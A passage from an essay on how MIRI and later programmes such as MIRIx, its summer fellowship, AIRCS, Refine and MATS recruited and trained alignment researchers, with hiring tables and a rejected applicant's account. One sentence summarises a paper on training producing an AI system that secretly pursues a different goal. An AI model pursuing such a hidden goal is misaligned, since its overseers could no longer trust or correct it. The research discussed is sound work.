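He began the April workshop with a tutorial on this work. The participants adjusted his program and arrived at the idea of modal agents, which are programs whose choices can be written as formulas of provability logic. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote software that worked out how any two such programs would act towards each other. Christiano devised PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. LaVictoire posted a draft in June. He cut a proof after a philosopher at the September workshop found a problem in it, and he fixed a gap that Fallenstein noticed in December. The finished paper went online in January 2014.

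Like Collins's laser builders, LaVictoire needed to meet people to make progress, but he had no supervisor. He had chosen the problem himself and worked on it for a year before the workshop, where the others criticised his work and collaborated with him as equals. This is evidence that a self-starter could contribute if the group gave him its attention for a while, which requires much less from senior researchers than an apprenticeship.

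The result also turned out to be less central than it first looked. LaVictoire described these contests between programs as a toy universe for studying ideas about decisions. *Logical induction* later drew MIRI away from reasoning based on proof, and *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how agents that use probabilities lose the cooperation that Löb's theorem had provided. A newcomer who had spent 2014 mastering modal agents would have had a lot to relearn.

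### Who came and whom MIRI hired

MIRI named the participants at 23 of the 27 workshops. The lists record 242 attendances by 112 people, 71 of whom came only once. Yudkowsky and LaVictoire came most often, 17 times each. The four workshops without names were part of the 2016 colloquium series, and a later copy of MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists their attendance as 20, 14, 20 and 20. The total number of participants is therefore probably higher than 112.

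Nine people appear in the participant lists first under another affiliation and later as MIRI researchers: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen. Herreshoff brings the total to ten, although the lists always give his employer as Google. MIRI (2017) announced that he and Eisenstat would start as research fellows that April. Two other participants, Alex Appel and Alex Zhu, were later listed under MIRI only as interns.

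| Researcher | First listed workshop | Affiliation then | Joined MIRI | Months between | Listed workshops before joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | March 2014 | 3 | 1 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | December 2015 | 7 | 1 |
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013 | Bristol University | March 2014 | 11 | 4 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016 | UC Berkeley | by November 2017 | 15 at most | 2 |
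| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin | March 2015 | 23 | 3 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | April 2017 | 23 | 4 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley (PhD) | September 2015 | 29 | 2 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013 | Stanford | by the end of 2015 | 32 at most | 1 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | accepted August 2016, started later | 37, to acceptance | 2 |
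| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012 | Google | April 2017 | 53 | 7 |

Most of the dates come from MIRI's announcements at the time. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) gives LaVictoire's date, and MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) welcomes Critch as the fifth research fellow. MIRI reported Garrabrant's arrival in December 2015. Demski accepted his fellowship before finishing his PhD, according to MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). For Taylor and Benson-Tilsen, we know only the latest possible date. Taylor must have joined by the end of 2015, because MIRI said in 2017 that it had started no new research fellowships since 2015.

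The two fastest hires had done a lot of work before they arrived. Soares had been studying from MIRI's list of recommended courses while working at Google, and wrote in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* that MIRI offered him a job soon after his first workshop. Garrabrant had been organising research meetings with friends. Most of the others were hired about two years or more after their first workshop. Even three weeks is too short to train anybody in research, so the workshops must mainly have helped MIRI recognise people who were nearly ready. In the growth model, the workshops affect the supply of self-starters, i, much more than the success rate of apprentices, p.

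Later workshops seem to have supplied fewer researchers. The first seven, up to May 2014, brought in 34 outsiders, meaning people who did not already work for MIRI when they first appeared on a list, and seven of them eventually joined the research staff. The six introductory workshops of 2015 brought in 35 more, of whom two joined, both from the first of the six. Another 36 outsiders first appear in 2016 or later, and only Benson-Tilsen joined. The first two groups make a fairer comparison, because the last group had less time to be hired before the lists end and many of its members came to workshops on machine learning. With numbers this small, the difference could still be luck.

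A likelier explanation is that the early workshops gathered people MIRI already knew. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on and off since the 2000s. LaVictoire and Fallenstein had taken part in online discussions of decision theory, Critch had helped to found CFAR, and the July 2013 workshop built on Demski's earlier work. If the first workshops drew on people whom MIRI's earlier outreach had attracted, recruiting seven of 34 outsiders is weak evidence of how many new people would arrive each year.

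MIRI was also limited in how fast it could absorb people. After doubling its research team in 2015, it slowed its growth in 2016 to integrate the new staff, pursue research and write up a backlog of results. This is some of the better evidence for limited mentor capacity, but it concerns people who had already been hired, and any team that doubles in a year may need time to settle. By November 2017 Critch, Taylor and LaVictoire had left, Critch for UC Berkeley and Taylor to work independently. Demski, Eisenstat, Herreshoff and Benson-Tilsen had joined in about the same period, so four recruits from the workshops did little more than replace three earlier ones.

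This evidence does not establish that the workshops caused the hires. MIRI told applicants for research jobs to attend a workshop, so we would expect a high attendance rate among the people it hired even if the workshops taught them nothing. MIRI also chose whom to invite, and presumably favoured people it already thought promising. A fair test would compare invitees with similar people who were not invited, but the lists leave out that group, as well as anyone who turned down a job.

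The records are also incomplete and, in places, out of date. MIRI described everyone at the August 2016 workshop on logic and probability as a veteran of earlier workshops, but Benson-Tilsen isn't on any earlier list, so he may have attended one that has no list of attendees. In May 2014 the lists still gave Soares's affiliation as Google and Fallenstein's as Bristol, two months after MIRI announced that it had hired them. The lists stop in July 2018, so they omit anyone who joined later.

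### Attendees who made their names elsewhere

Several participants became better known, for other kinds of alignment research, than anyone MIRI hired from the workshops. Paul Christiano attended seven of the workshops whose participants are named, more than anyone else who never joined the staff. He went on to OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike attended in 2013 and 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford then hired him to work on machine learning, including a joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind, and he later co-led OpenAI's alignment team. Victoria Krakovna, who attended in 2015 and 2016, joined DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI intern at the 2018 workshop, later led alignment research at Anthropic.

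The machine learning workshops attracted several more. Dylan Hadfield-Menell attended the first, in August 2016, and later ran an academic laboratory that *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* describes as working on value alignment. Dan Hendrycks, later director of the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, both attended the April 2017 workshop.

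MIRI could clearly attract talented people early in their careers. But most of the names from the machine learning workshops are weak evidence about agent foundations, because those people came for a different subject and may never have considered this one. Christiano and Leike are more informative, since both did serious work in the field. Christiano was a MIRI research associate in 2013 and contributed to the results on truth and on cooperation. Leike wrote *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with Taylor and Fallenstein, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists it among the year's output.

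A shortage of mentors cannot easily explain why Christiano did not stay, because he was already an independent researcher and worked with the senior people for years. He could have found the problems unpromising, which would support the view that the field stayed small because its problems were hard. He could equally have thought that work on machine learning mattered more, or simply preferred it. We cannot tell from the attendance lists which of these motives he had, but the lists do suggest that interest was often partial. Twenty-seven outsiders came back for at least one more workshop and do not appear on any list as MIRI staff or interns. They gave the problems several days or weeks, but this did not lead to a job, whether because of their choice or MIRI's.

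### MIRIx and research without a senior member

Only people who could travel to Berkeley could attend workshops there. In May 2014 MIRI launched MIRIx, a programme that paid the expenses of people elsewhere who organised their own. According to MIRI (2014), a MIRIx workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI papers together and going out to dinner, or it could be several days of research on a particular problem. Sometimes a MIRI researcher would visit the first meeting, or join by video call, to give tutorials and answer questions.

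The name MIRIx predates the programme. Garrabrant and a few others wanted to run events like MIRI's own and called them "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI did not want people to think it was running them, so it suggested the name MIRIx, modelled on TEDx. Garrabrant was therefore organising his own research about a year before his first listed workshop, which makes him the clearest example of a self-starter among the people MIRI hired.

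MIRI said it funded the groups so that more people would hear and think about AI safety problems, and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or to hire. Training was not a stated aim, except as a by-product of the first. The programme eventually listed 15 groups, in places as far apart as Canberra, Kagoshima, Prague, Tel Aviv and Fort Collins, Colorado.

The Los Angeles group has the best record. One member, Evan Lloyd, presented *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* at a 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute. The paper is about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too laborious to check, and its authors include Garrabrant, Demski and Lloyd, according to MIRI. Alex Mennen, listed as the group's contact, was a MIRI intern in 2018. A local group could produce research and recruits,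 though this one included Garrabrant, who would probably have stood out anywhere.

MIRIx events also drew experienced researchers. FHI hosted one with MIRI to develop the technical agenda for AI safety, and those present included Christiano and the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Other groups struggled to keep going. When MIRI reported a revival in early 2019, the Seattle group was restarting, Vancouver was looking for more members, and a group in Irvine, California, was just being set up. MIRI discontinued the MIRIx programme in 2024.

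That 2019 announcement introduced the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which MIRI's research team wrote for these groups. It opens with a solid iron cube, a metre on each side. Lifting it would take about 150 people, but only about ten can stand around it. The team wanted local groups to give more people a place to stand, and did not want MIRI to become "the bottleneck or authority" on how to think about the problem. The team came close to admitting that mentor capacity was limited, and proposed that people start without mentors.

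Most of the guide's advice would suit a group with no senior member, although it never discusses that case explicitly. It mainly recommends against studying first and contributing later, since there is always more to read and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough. It advises members to write down what they themselves do not understand, pick the question that interests them most, and restate it until it is a claim that is definitely true or false. They should look for the simplest case that still confuses them. They can read papers when a question requires it, but fewer than half of their meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should centre on existing material. The team said that much of MIRI's own progress came this way.

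Under the practical instructions, a founder should first try doing research with one or two other people, and only then invite three to six more. The group should elect a president, be selective about full membership, and split up for discussions of about 45 minutes. In each discussion, one person tries to convey an idea while another tries to draw it out, restating it in different words and turning it into formal statements where possible. The listener should hold back criticism until the vague idea has become a definite proposal.

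This procedure gives a group without an expert some way to catch its mistakes. If members can turn a hunch into a mathematical claim, they can check the proof themselves. It is much harder for them to tell whether the claim matters, and for that the guide relies on their own taste. It says that progress is easier when taste drives the work than when people measure themselves by external standards. A senior researcher would normally help to form that taste, but a group of beginners has to develop it while already depending on it. LaVictoire had a PhD in mathematics and still needed Slepnev to tell him that his first attempt was fatally flawed. The guide does not claim to have solved this problem. It calls its advice on group dynamics half-baked, and its last questions for readers include how progress gets made at all.

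## Summer fellowships and recruitment workshops

MIRI ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) every summer from 2015 to 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The program lasted two or three weeks and was the closest thing MIRI offered to a taught course in agent foundations research. It was for people in between participants in MIRI's Berkeley workshops, whom MIRI expected to arrive with some research taste, and members of local study groups, who had to develop theirs without a senior researcher.

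### How MSFP chose and taught its fellows

The first run was a last-minute idea. CFAR advertised it late, and readers pointed out that most people already had summer plans. At first, the organisers planned to go ahead only if at least 14 good people signed up. They had considered waiting a year, but applications were better than they had feared. They also doubted that they could have run it in 2014, because many of the mathematicians now applying had only recently become interested in AI risk.

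CFAR looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites, and it interviewed applicants. By 2019 the process had become more orderly. Applications closed on 31 March, finalists had interviews in the first half of April, and each finalist was then accepted, rejected or put on the waiting list. Fellows paid nothing for food or lodging. The number of applicants in any year is unclear, so we cannot say how selective the programme was.

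MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the clearest timetable. Fellows began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day. They then had a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, three days of working together on research topics, and another day off. The last three days combined forecasting practice, individual conversations with MIRI researchers, discussions of how to think like someone trying to break a system, and planning for future work. Only three of the 16 days were set aside for research, and the CFAR retreat was longer than the course on MIRI's research agenda.

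The organisers named four abilities that they wanted to build, and the list changed over time. In 2018, when the programme was called *AI Summer Fellows Program*, the four were CFAR's reasoning techniques, careful thinking about philosophically confusing subjects, forecasting of AI and of attempts to make it safe, and technical research, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. The 2019 list was more ambitious:

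- understanding how one's own mind reaches conclusions, and allowing for its biases;
- noticing where an argument does not connect, and asking what a belief really rests on;
- knowing where the leading alignment researchers disagree and why, well enough to evaluate their proposals;
- "generative research skill", which included finding a good question, spotting promising leads and working well with other researchers.

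In 2019, summer fellows spent part of the programme following their own interests and confusions instead of assigned topics, according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*. They also practised double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. Christiano and Critch visited to describe their research agendas, so the fellows learned about approaches other than MIRI's.

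### What became of the fellows

| Year | Length | Participants | Reported hires or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | three weeks | at least 14 planned | one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers |
| 2016 | 16 days | 14 | no figures |
| 2017 | no figures | no figures | no figures |
| 2018 | 27 June to 14 July | 20 to 24 planned | 28 posts from a writing day |
| 2019 | 9 to 24 August | 31 | 34 posts from a writing day |

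Only the 2015 cohort has a hiring figure, and MIRI did not name the three people. The full-time researcher was probably Garrabrant. MIRI said the 2015 fellowship and that summer's six workshops had jointly led to job offers to him and to Bárász, one of the Google engineers from the April 2013 workshop. Garrabrant was already organising his own research before he came, so he did not need the three-week July fellowship to become a researcher. It is unclear whether Bárász ever joined. In September 2015 MIRI said he would start later that year, but the following July he still planned to join "at a future date", and the workshop lists never describe him as a MIRI researcher.

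The two later cohorts left a different kind of record, a set of online posts from each year. On 10 July 2018 everyone at the programme spent a day writing up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts, which appear under 24 names. The two highest-voted posts were by Garrabrant and Demski, who were on MIRI's staff. In 2019 the participants wrote 34 posts in under 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1*. The two highest-voted posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) were by a fellow, Daniel Kokotajlo. Votes measure what readers of the site liked, and one of his posts was about who would gain power as AI advanced, a topic with a much wider audience than provability logic.

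The posts vary widely in how finished they are. In 2019 John Wentworth posted a proof about logical induction, which simulates a market where traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. He argued that anything meeting Garrabrant's standard for a logical inductor can be represented as such a market. Donald Hobson's post was the first part of an attempt to solve a problem in decision theory, how to reason about choices that a program will not make. He redrew propositional logic as a graph in which proving a theorem means finding a path between equivalent statements. When a reader asked why anyone would want this, Hobson replied that the graph would be useful if he could show how to apply it to the problem, which he had not finished doing.

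A day of writing shows that most fellows had something to say. It can't show how many could choose a good problem and make progress on it for a year. For that we have to look at what individuals did later, and only a few are easy to trace:

- Evan Hubinger posted in 2018, the summer of his MIRI internship, and MIRI hired him as a researcher the next year. Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse posted on the same day. The three of them, with Garrabrant and Chris van Merwijk, wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential paper on how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.
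- Wentworth became an independent researcher in agent foundations and later trained others.
- Kokotajlo became known for forecasting AI progress.

All three entries describe successes, which are much easier to find than fellows who went on to other work. They also suggest that some of the programme's best graduates did not join the field it taught. The 2019 paper is conceptual but concerns machine learning systems, and Hubinger ended up at Anthropic. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called that year's programme "very successful" and highlighted posts by Wentworth, Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Adele Lopez. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published a follow-up of a whole cohort, so outsiders can't work out what share of the fellows became independent.

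### A shorter workshop for engineers

In February 2018 MIRI and CFAR began running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop lasting four and a half or five days. The organisers described it as happening about every two months, but MIRI (2019) counted eight workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. Each had about 15 to 20 participants, and the hosts paid all participants' expenses. From 2018 CFAR devoted about a third of its staff time to the series (CFAR 2019), while MIRI covered the direct costs and lent researchers to teach.

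MSFP focused more on mathematics and was for people interested in the open problems of *Embedded Agency*, while AIRCS focused more on computer science and accepted people who knew almost nothing about AI safety. AIRCS staff taught reasoning techniques and led discussions of how dangerous AI might be and how soon, rather than trying to get participants through several days of research.

MIRI said that it also typically drew its hires and job trials from the AIRCS workshops. By then it was looking mostly for engineers to work on research that it kept private by default. In November 2018 Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who did most of the technical interviewing, wrote that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, and would probably hire about ten in the coming year. A year later it had hired around five. Shlegeris, who began recruiting in late 2017, said he had come to think MIRI had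 to be pickier about technical skill than he first believed.

When people Shlegeris wanted to work with decided against alignment, it was most often because they had chosen another cause they considered important. Others did not want to leave comfortable, well-paid jobs, or thought advanced AI was too far off to be urgent. One took a job that looked more fun and made better use of skills built up over years. Shlegeris considered these people more technically able than himself. The limit here was the number of good people willing to come, so more mentors would not have helped much. But programming for an existing project is a different job from agent foundations research, and MIRI could have lacked both willing engineers and mentors for theorists.

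### A candidate's account of being turned down

MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to an unusually detailed account of this process by Arthur Milchior, who had applied to MIRI and attended AIRCS. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines, and sometimes programmed. In February 2019 he saw that Yudkowsky had shared a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. Milchior did not think he fitted that description exactly, but decided to let MIRI judge.

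Milchior began with an online quiz, which he found very easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, one about his background and the other about computer science, including a short programming exercise. Next, MIRI set him a two-day programming task and paid him more for two hours of it than a French doctoral student earned in a day. It invited him to AIRCS before he had done the task. Shlegeris later explained that he had expected Milchior to do well, and Milchior did.

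The workshop went less well. Much of it had nothing to do with AI. Participants practised CFAR's techniques on problems in their own lives and took part in "circling", a group exercise in which they said what they were feeling and thinking at that moment. Milchior's biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the people teaching him to solve it might also decide whether to hire him. A staff member told him to treat the week as a chance to meet people, not as an interview. Half a week after the workshop ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to go further with Milchior "right now".

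Milchior thought this was because he had found most of the discussions too general to contribute to, doubted that the danger was as great as the staff believed, and had said so openly. One staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. But he had explained at his first interview that he had read little of MIRI's work and was unsure about the danger, so he did not understand why MIRI had taken him so far. By the end he still did not know what his job would have been if MIRI had hired him.

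Shlegeris replied publicly soon after the account appeared. He called Milchior a really smart, good programmer and disputed several remarks Milchior had attributed to staff. He wrote that before the workshop, his best guess had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately. Inviting him had been a gamble that he would fit in anyway, Shlegeris explained, and it had failed. Milchior answered that he would have liked to know this beforehand. Shlegeris agreed that combining the workshop with a job application was awkward and said he wished he knew how to do it better. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme and that she hoped its participants would go on to many kinds of AI safety work.

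The two men disagreed about details but gave compatible accounts of the decision. Milchior got into the workshop because of his technical ability, but MIRI did not take him on because he lacked a background in AI safety. The workshop let MIRI see how he thought about the problem, and four days of classes did not change his thinking enough to affect the decision.

An apprentice can pick up background from a mentor, so an organisation with supervisors to spare might have taken on Milchior, a trained logician who had passed its programming test. Another participant told him that an expert on logic and automata theory was just what he had needed that week. But the case fits a shortage of mentors only loosely, because nobody at MIRI said that it lacked the time to teach him, and he was applying for an internship on a programming team, not for an apprenticeship in agent foundations. His doubts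 about the danger could have been reason enough to turn him down. An employer that works on one risk has an obvious interest in people who believe in it, but a field short of people then loses able sceptics, who might have helped its members decide whether the problems were the right ones.

### Internships, associates and retraining grants

Interns and associates worked with MIRI for longer. In 2015 MIRI took on three research interns. Kaya Stechly and Rafael Cosman tidied up and consolidated old results, and Jack Gallagher worked on describing one formal system for mathematics inside another. This work suited beginners because someone else had already chosen the problem, but it gave them less practice in choosing problems themselves. Mennen, who like Hubinger was an intern in 2018, also published on that summer's writing day.

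MIRI's research associates offer a better comparison with MSFP. They were mostly unpaid collaborators until 2015, when MIRI began paying people based elsewhere to spend significant time on its research. It named seven who contributed significantly that year: Armstrong, Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and Kaj Sotala. Benson-Tilsen, Demski and Garrabrant later joined the research staff, a high proportion, though MIRI presumably chose associates who were already doing good work. The arrangement let both sides try working together before anyone moved to Berkeley, and MIRI could judge an associate by months of results.

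The AI Safety Retraining Program, which Shlegeris managed, served another group, programmers and other technical people considering a career change. It paid them to study machine learning for three months. A $150,000 grant covered stipends, structure and guidance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. There are no figures for how many people took part or what they did next. Someone preparing for agent foundations research would have needed other subjects more than machine learning.

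In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI's general support, and MIRI's plans for the money included the summer fellowship, the AIRCS workshops for computer scientists and internships. The pandemic then stopped most of CFAR's public work. MIRI also discontinued the research programmes it had been using AIRCS to recruit for, and by October 2021 CFAR did not expect to revive the workshops in the same form.

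### Could two weeks do more than select?

Two weeks is just over 1% of the three-year apprenticeship in the growth model, and fellows had to share the teachers. If five senior researchers had each spent three hours a day in individual conversations throughout the 14-day programme in 2019, each of the 31 fellows would have had less than seven hours. Nobody learns to judge research problems in that time, particularly when it can take years to find out whether a judgement was right.

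But people who are nearly ready can learn a lot from a short visit. Collins's laser builders often needed only a few visits and telephone calls to get a laser working, because they already knew how to run a laboratory. A strong mathematician who has read MIRI's papers may be held back by a few misunderstandings that a researcher could clear up in an afternoon. Wentworth might be an example. He published four posts on the 2019 writing day, so he probably arrived with plenty of ideas, and the fellowship gave him people to discuss them with and a reason to write them down.

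The fellowship could also help people find collaborators. *Risks from Learned Optimization* came from a collaboration between three people from one summer's cohort and a MIRI researcher. Members of such a group can keep teaching each other after the course ends, while taking little of the senior researchers' time. In the growth model, this would raise the number of self-starters, i, and perhaps the share of later apprentices who succeed, p, without adding mentor capacity.

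In 2016 MIRI said that the fellowship had been useful for identifying people to hire, but that its main purpose was to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition. The evidence that it helped with hiring is better, because we know the names, or at least the number, of Garrabrant and the other early recruits. To judge whether it developed skills, we would need to know what the fellows would have done without it. The 2019 waiting list offered a way to find out, since the people on it had reached the final round and narrowly missed a place. If they had gone on to do as much alignment research as the fellows did, the fellowship probably added little. However, a waiting list for about 30 places would have been short, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

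## Training people to choose their own research problems

MIRI listed finding a good question among the skills it hoped to teach at its 2019 summer fellowship, but the fellowship lasted only two weeks, which left little time to practise. From late 2021 other organisations ran programmes that lasted from one month to more than a year. The organisers disagreed about how much of a senior researcher's time a trainee needs, and those of two programmes thought close supervision could do harm.

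### From set problems to chosen ones

An able trainee can learn Löb's theorem from a textbook and then prove a small extension that a mentor suggests. In both cases, somebody else has already decided that the work is worth doing. An independent researcher has to decide that alone, and there are few ways in agent foundations to find out whether the decision was a good one.

Adam Shimi, who ran the Refine training programme at the alignment company Conjecture, wrote in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that even established researchers got little useful feedback on the Alignment Forum, and newcomers got almost none. The main alternative was to ask other researchers directly, but newcomers usually didn't know any.

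Theorists also lack experiments that could correct them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, made this point in the discussion under AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a proposal for a training seminar. Nobody has a vastly superhuman mind to examine, so researchers have to create their own feedback by reasoning about one. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen recommended a game for this called builder/breaker, in which the player proposes a design for a safe AI and then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He told beginners to start with complete designs, because someone who works on a single component may be pushing the difficulty into another part. The game can expose a bad idea, but a player who fails to break a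 design may have missed the flaw.

Experienced people also disagree about which problems matter. Benson-Tilsen compared most agent foundations research to mathematicians in ancient Greece amusing themselves when the goal is to reach the moon. He thought such work was healthy and might lead to something like calculus, but only after a very long time. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who attended MIRI's 2019 fellowship, is more confident that he knows which problems to work on. His *MATS Models* (2022) says that most newcomers waste years on minor problems or dead ends. He considered it no accident that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had all arrived at essentially the same problem, namely how to match the concepts inside an AI system to the things people care about. Two good mentors could therefore give a trainee opposite verdicts on the same project. A group like Dovetail, which wants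 to help form the field's paradigm, cannot give its trainees an agreed standard, because developing one is part of the work.

Trainees also need to produce results they can show others. Benson-Tilsen warned that the most important problems tend to be hard to explain, and so attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, commented under the AFFINE proposal that his main difficulty was getting people to seriously attempt the hard problems. Some instead took up interesting, tractable questions of little consequence, while others read more papers or learned more mathematics, which can be hard work but has a clear path.

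A mentor can help with all of this, but trainees may adopt the mentor's assumptions along with the skills. Shimi worried that the personal contact that passes on tacit knowledge also passes on a way of seeing the problem, making it hard for trainees to explore a very different approach later. Sharing a teacher's assumptions does little harm in a settled science, but if a teacher in a pre-paradigmatic field is wrong, all of their students may fail for the same reason.

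Benson-Tilsen advised mentors to give motivated trainees firm but very abstract guidance, as a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider variety of moves instead of saying where to put a foot. But he also thought that newcomers often question assumptions lazily, by asking whatever sounds most fundamental, to avoid hearing what an experienced person has learned. A mentor therefore has to teach the lessons of past failures without passing on every conclusion drawn from them. Benson-Tilsen had tried this with a number of people and described his success as "unknown". Nobody in this debate compared similar trainees with and without close mentors, so the harm from copying mentors is plausible but unproven.

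### Refine's search for new agendas

Shimi designed Refine around that worry. It ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He wanted to produce conceptual researchers who, like Wentworth and Christiano, had radically different agendas of their own. Other programmes trained people in existing agendas, which he called the "accelerated PhD model".

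Shimi himself mentored all five of Refine's participants, although a commenter later wrote that they had no mentors. They did lack a supervisor who worked on the same subject as they did. Shimi saw himself as a generalist who could find merits and faults in almost any approach, and he hoped that having a generalist mentor would leave participants freer to develop their own ideas. The arrangement would also save the time of the few established conceptual researchers, which he considered scarce.

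The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and ways of reasoning about alignment. For the remaining ten, each participant developed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, which parts were interesting and where it failed. If there was no clear way to improve the idea, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise, they next worked on the questions raised in the discussion. Shimi did not require wide reading, advanced mathematics or a background in machine learning, and thought that field-builders and applicants overrated all three.

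The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot by themselves, and one was fairly new to it. A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi gave it 0 out of 5 on its main aim in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He listed the outcomes without attaching names:

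- Two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out a research idea.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping other people to enter or work in the field.
- One felt a need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

He blamed this on not pursuing his goal hard enough. He had looked for very resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, but he advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists, so his applicants resembled one another and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. In hindsight he thought that a programme like his had to select much harder for people who want to start at once, can bear the emotional and material strain of working alone, have ideas of their own and can learn from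 their mistakes. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each needed to improve on at least one. He also thought he should have begun with more exercises, a survey of current research and an early effort to find holes in existing models of alignment. In his view, the participants gained a deep understanding of the problem, but too late for his feedback on their ideas to be as useful as it could have been.

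Refine did well by other measures. Its participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

In a later discussion, one commenter thought it harsh to judge Refine only by whether it had produced genuinely new directions. The commenter argued that even a perfectly run programme would rarely do so, and that the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another suggested asking whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to promising new directions. Both thought three months was too short.

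The arithmetic supports the first commenter. If each participant had a one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At one in ten, it would produce none 59% of the time. Getting none would be surprising only if the true rate were around 45% or more, and it is hard to see why anyone would have expected a rate that high.

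Shimi's target was also stricter than independence, since a researcher can choose worthwhile problems and make progress on them without inventing a new approach to the whole field. The two participants pursuing their own ideas had at least chosen their problems, though it was too early to tell whether they would make progress. If both succeeded, Refine's success rate would be 40%, twice the rate in the growth model's example. However, some participants had worked in alignment before Refine, so that rate would not be due to the programme alone.

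Shimi decided not to run it again because he had come to think that training new researchers leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. That might be sensible if there were plenty of time, but he had a plan for working on the question himself and thought others were better at field-building. Senior researchers who reason this way choose to mentor less. Spending years training a successor becomes less attractive the more urgent people think the problem is, and extra funding for training places would not change that.

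### MATS and its mentors

Shimi was happy to leave the job to programmes such as MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), then known as SERI MATS. MATS places each trainee, or fellow, with an established researcher and provides housing, offices and funding. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for this extension got it. MATS's *Winter 2024* says that fellows develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent as the programme goes on.

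MATS is much larger than any programme MIRI ran. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. It has about 100 mentors per cohort, or five for every six fellows, so alignment as a whole has many people willing to supervise. But theory is only one of its five tracks; the others are empirical research, technical governance, policy and strategy, and computing infrastructure. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said it wanted its research to be less dominated by interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models. A hundred mentors across these tracks may include very few who could supervise a project on Vingean reflection.

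MATS also selects fellows differently from Refine. For the empirical track in 2026, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and personal skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the mentors' work. This scoring makes sense for finding people who can contribute to an existing project within 12 weeks, but it would count against the outsiders Shimi had hoped to attract. One participant in the 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later cohorts, which moved closer to an apprenticeship.

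### Wentworth's attempt to teach judgement

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth used his stream, or group of fellows, to test his ideas about how to produce strong researchers. He put fellows in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the theorist express ideas and wrote up the team's work. He chose this arrangement because he rarely found even two of these skills in one person and thought at most three people could actively work on the same thing at once.

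To guard against copying, the distillitator asks for examples and restates what the theorist has said, but does not suggest solutions or steer the conversation. Wentworth thought vague intuitions were fragile, and that a listener with a clearer idea could easily replace the speaker's idea with their own. MIRI had given similar advice to its local study groups, though Wentworth credited his version to Soares.

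Fellows practised turning an intuition into mathematics, which Wentworth illustrated with a party:

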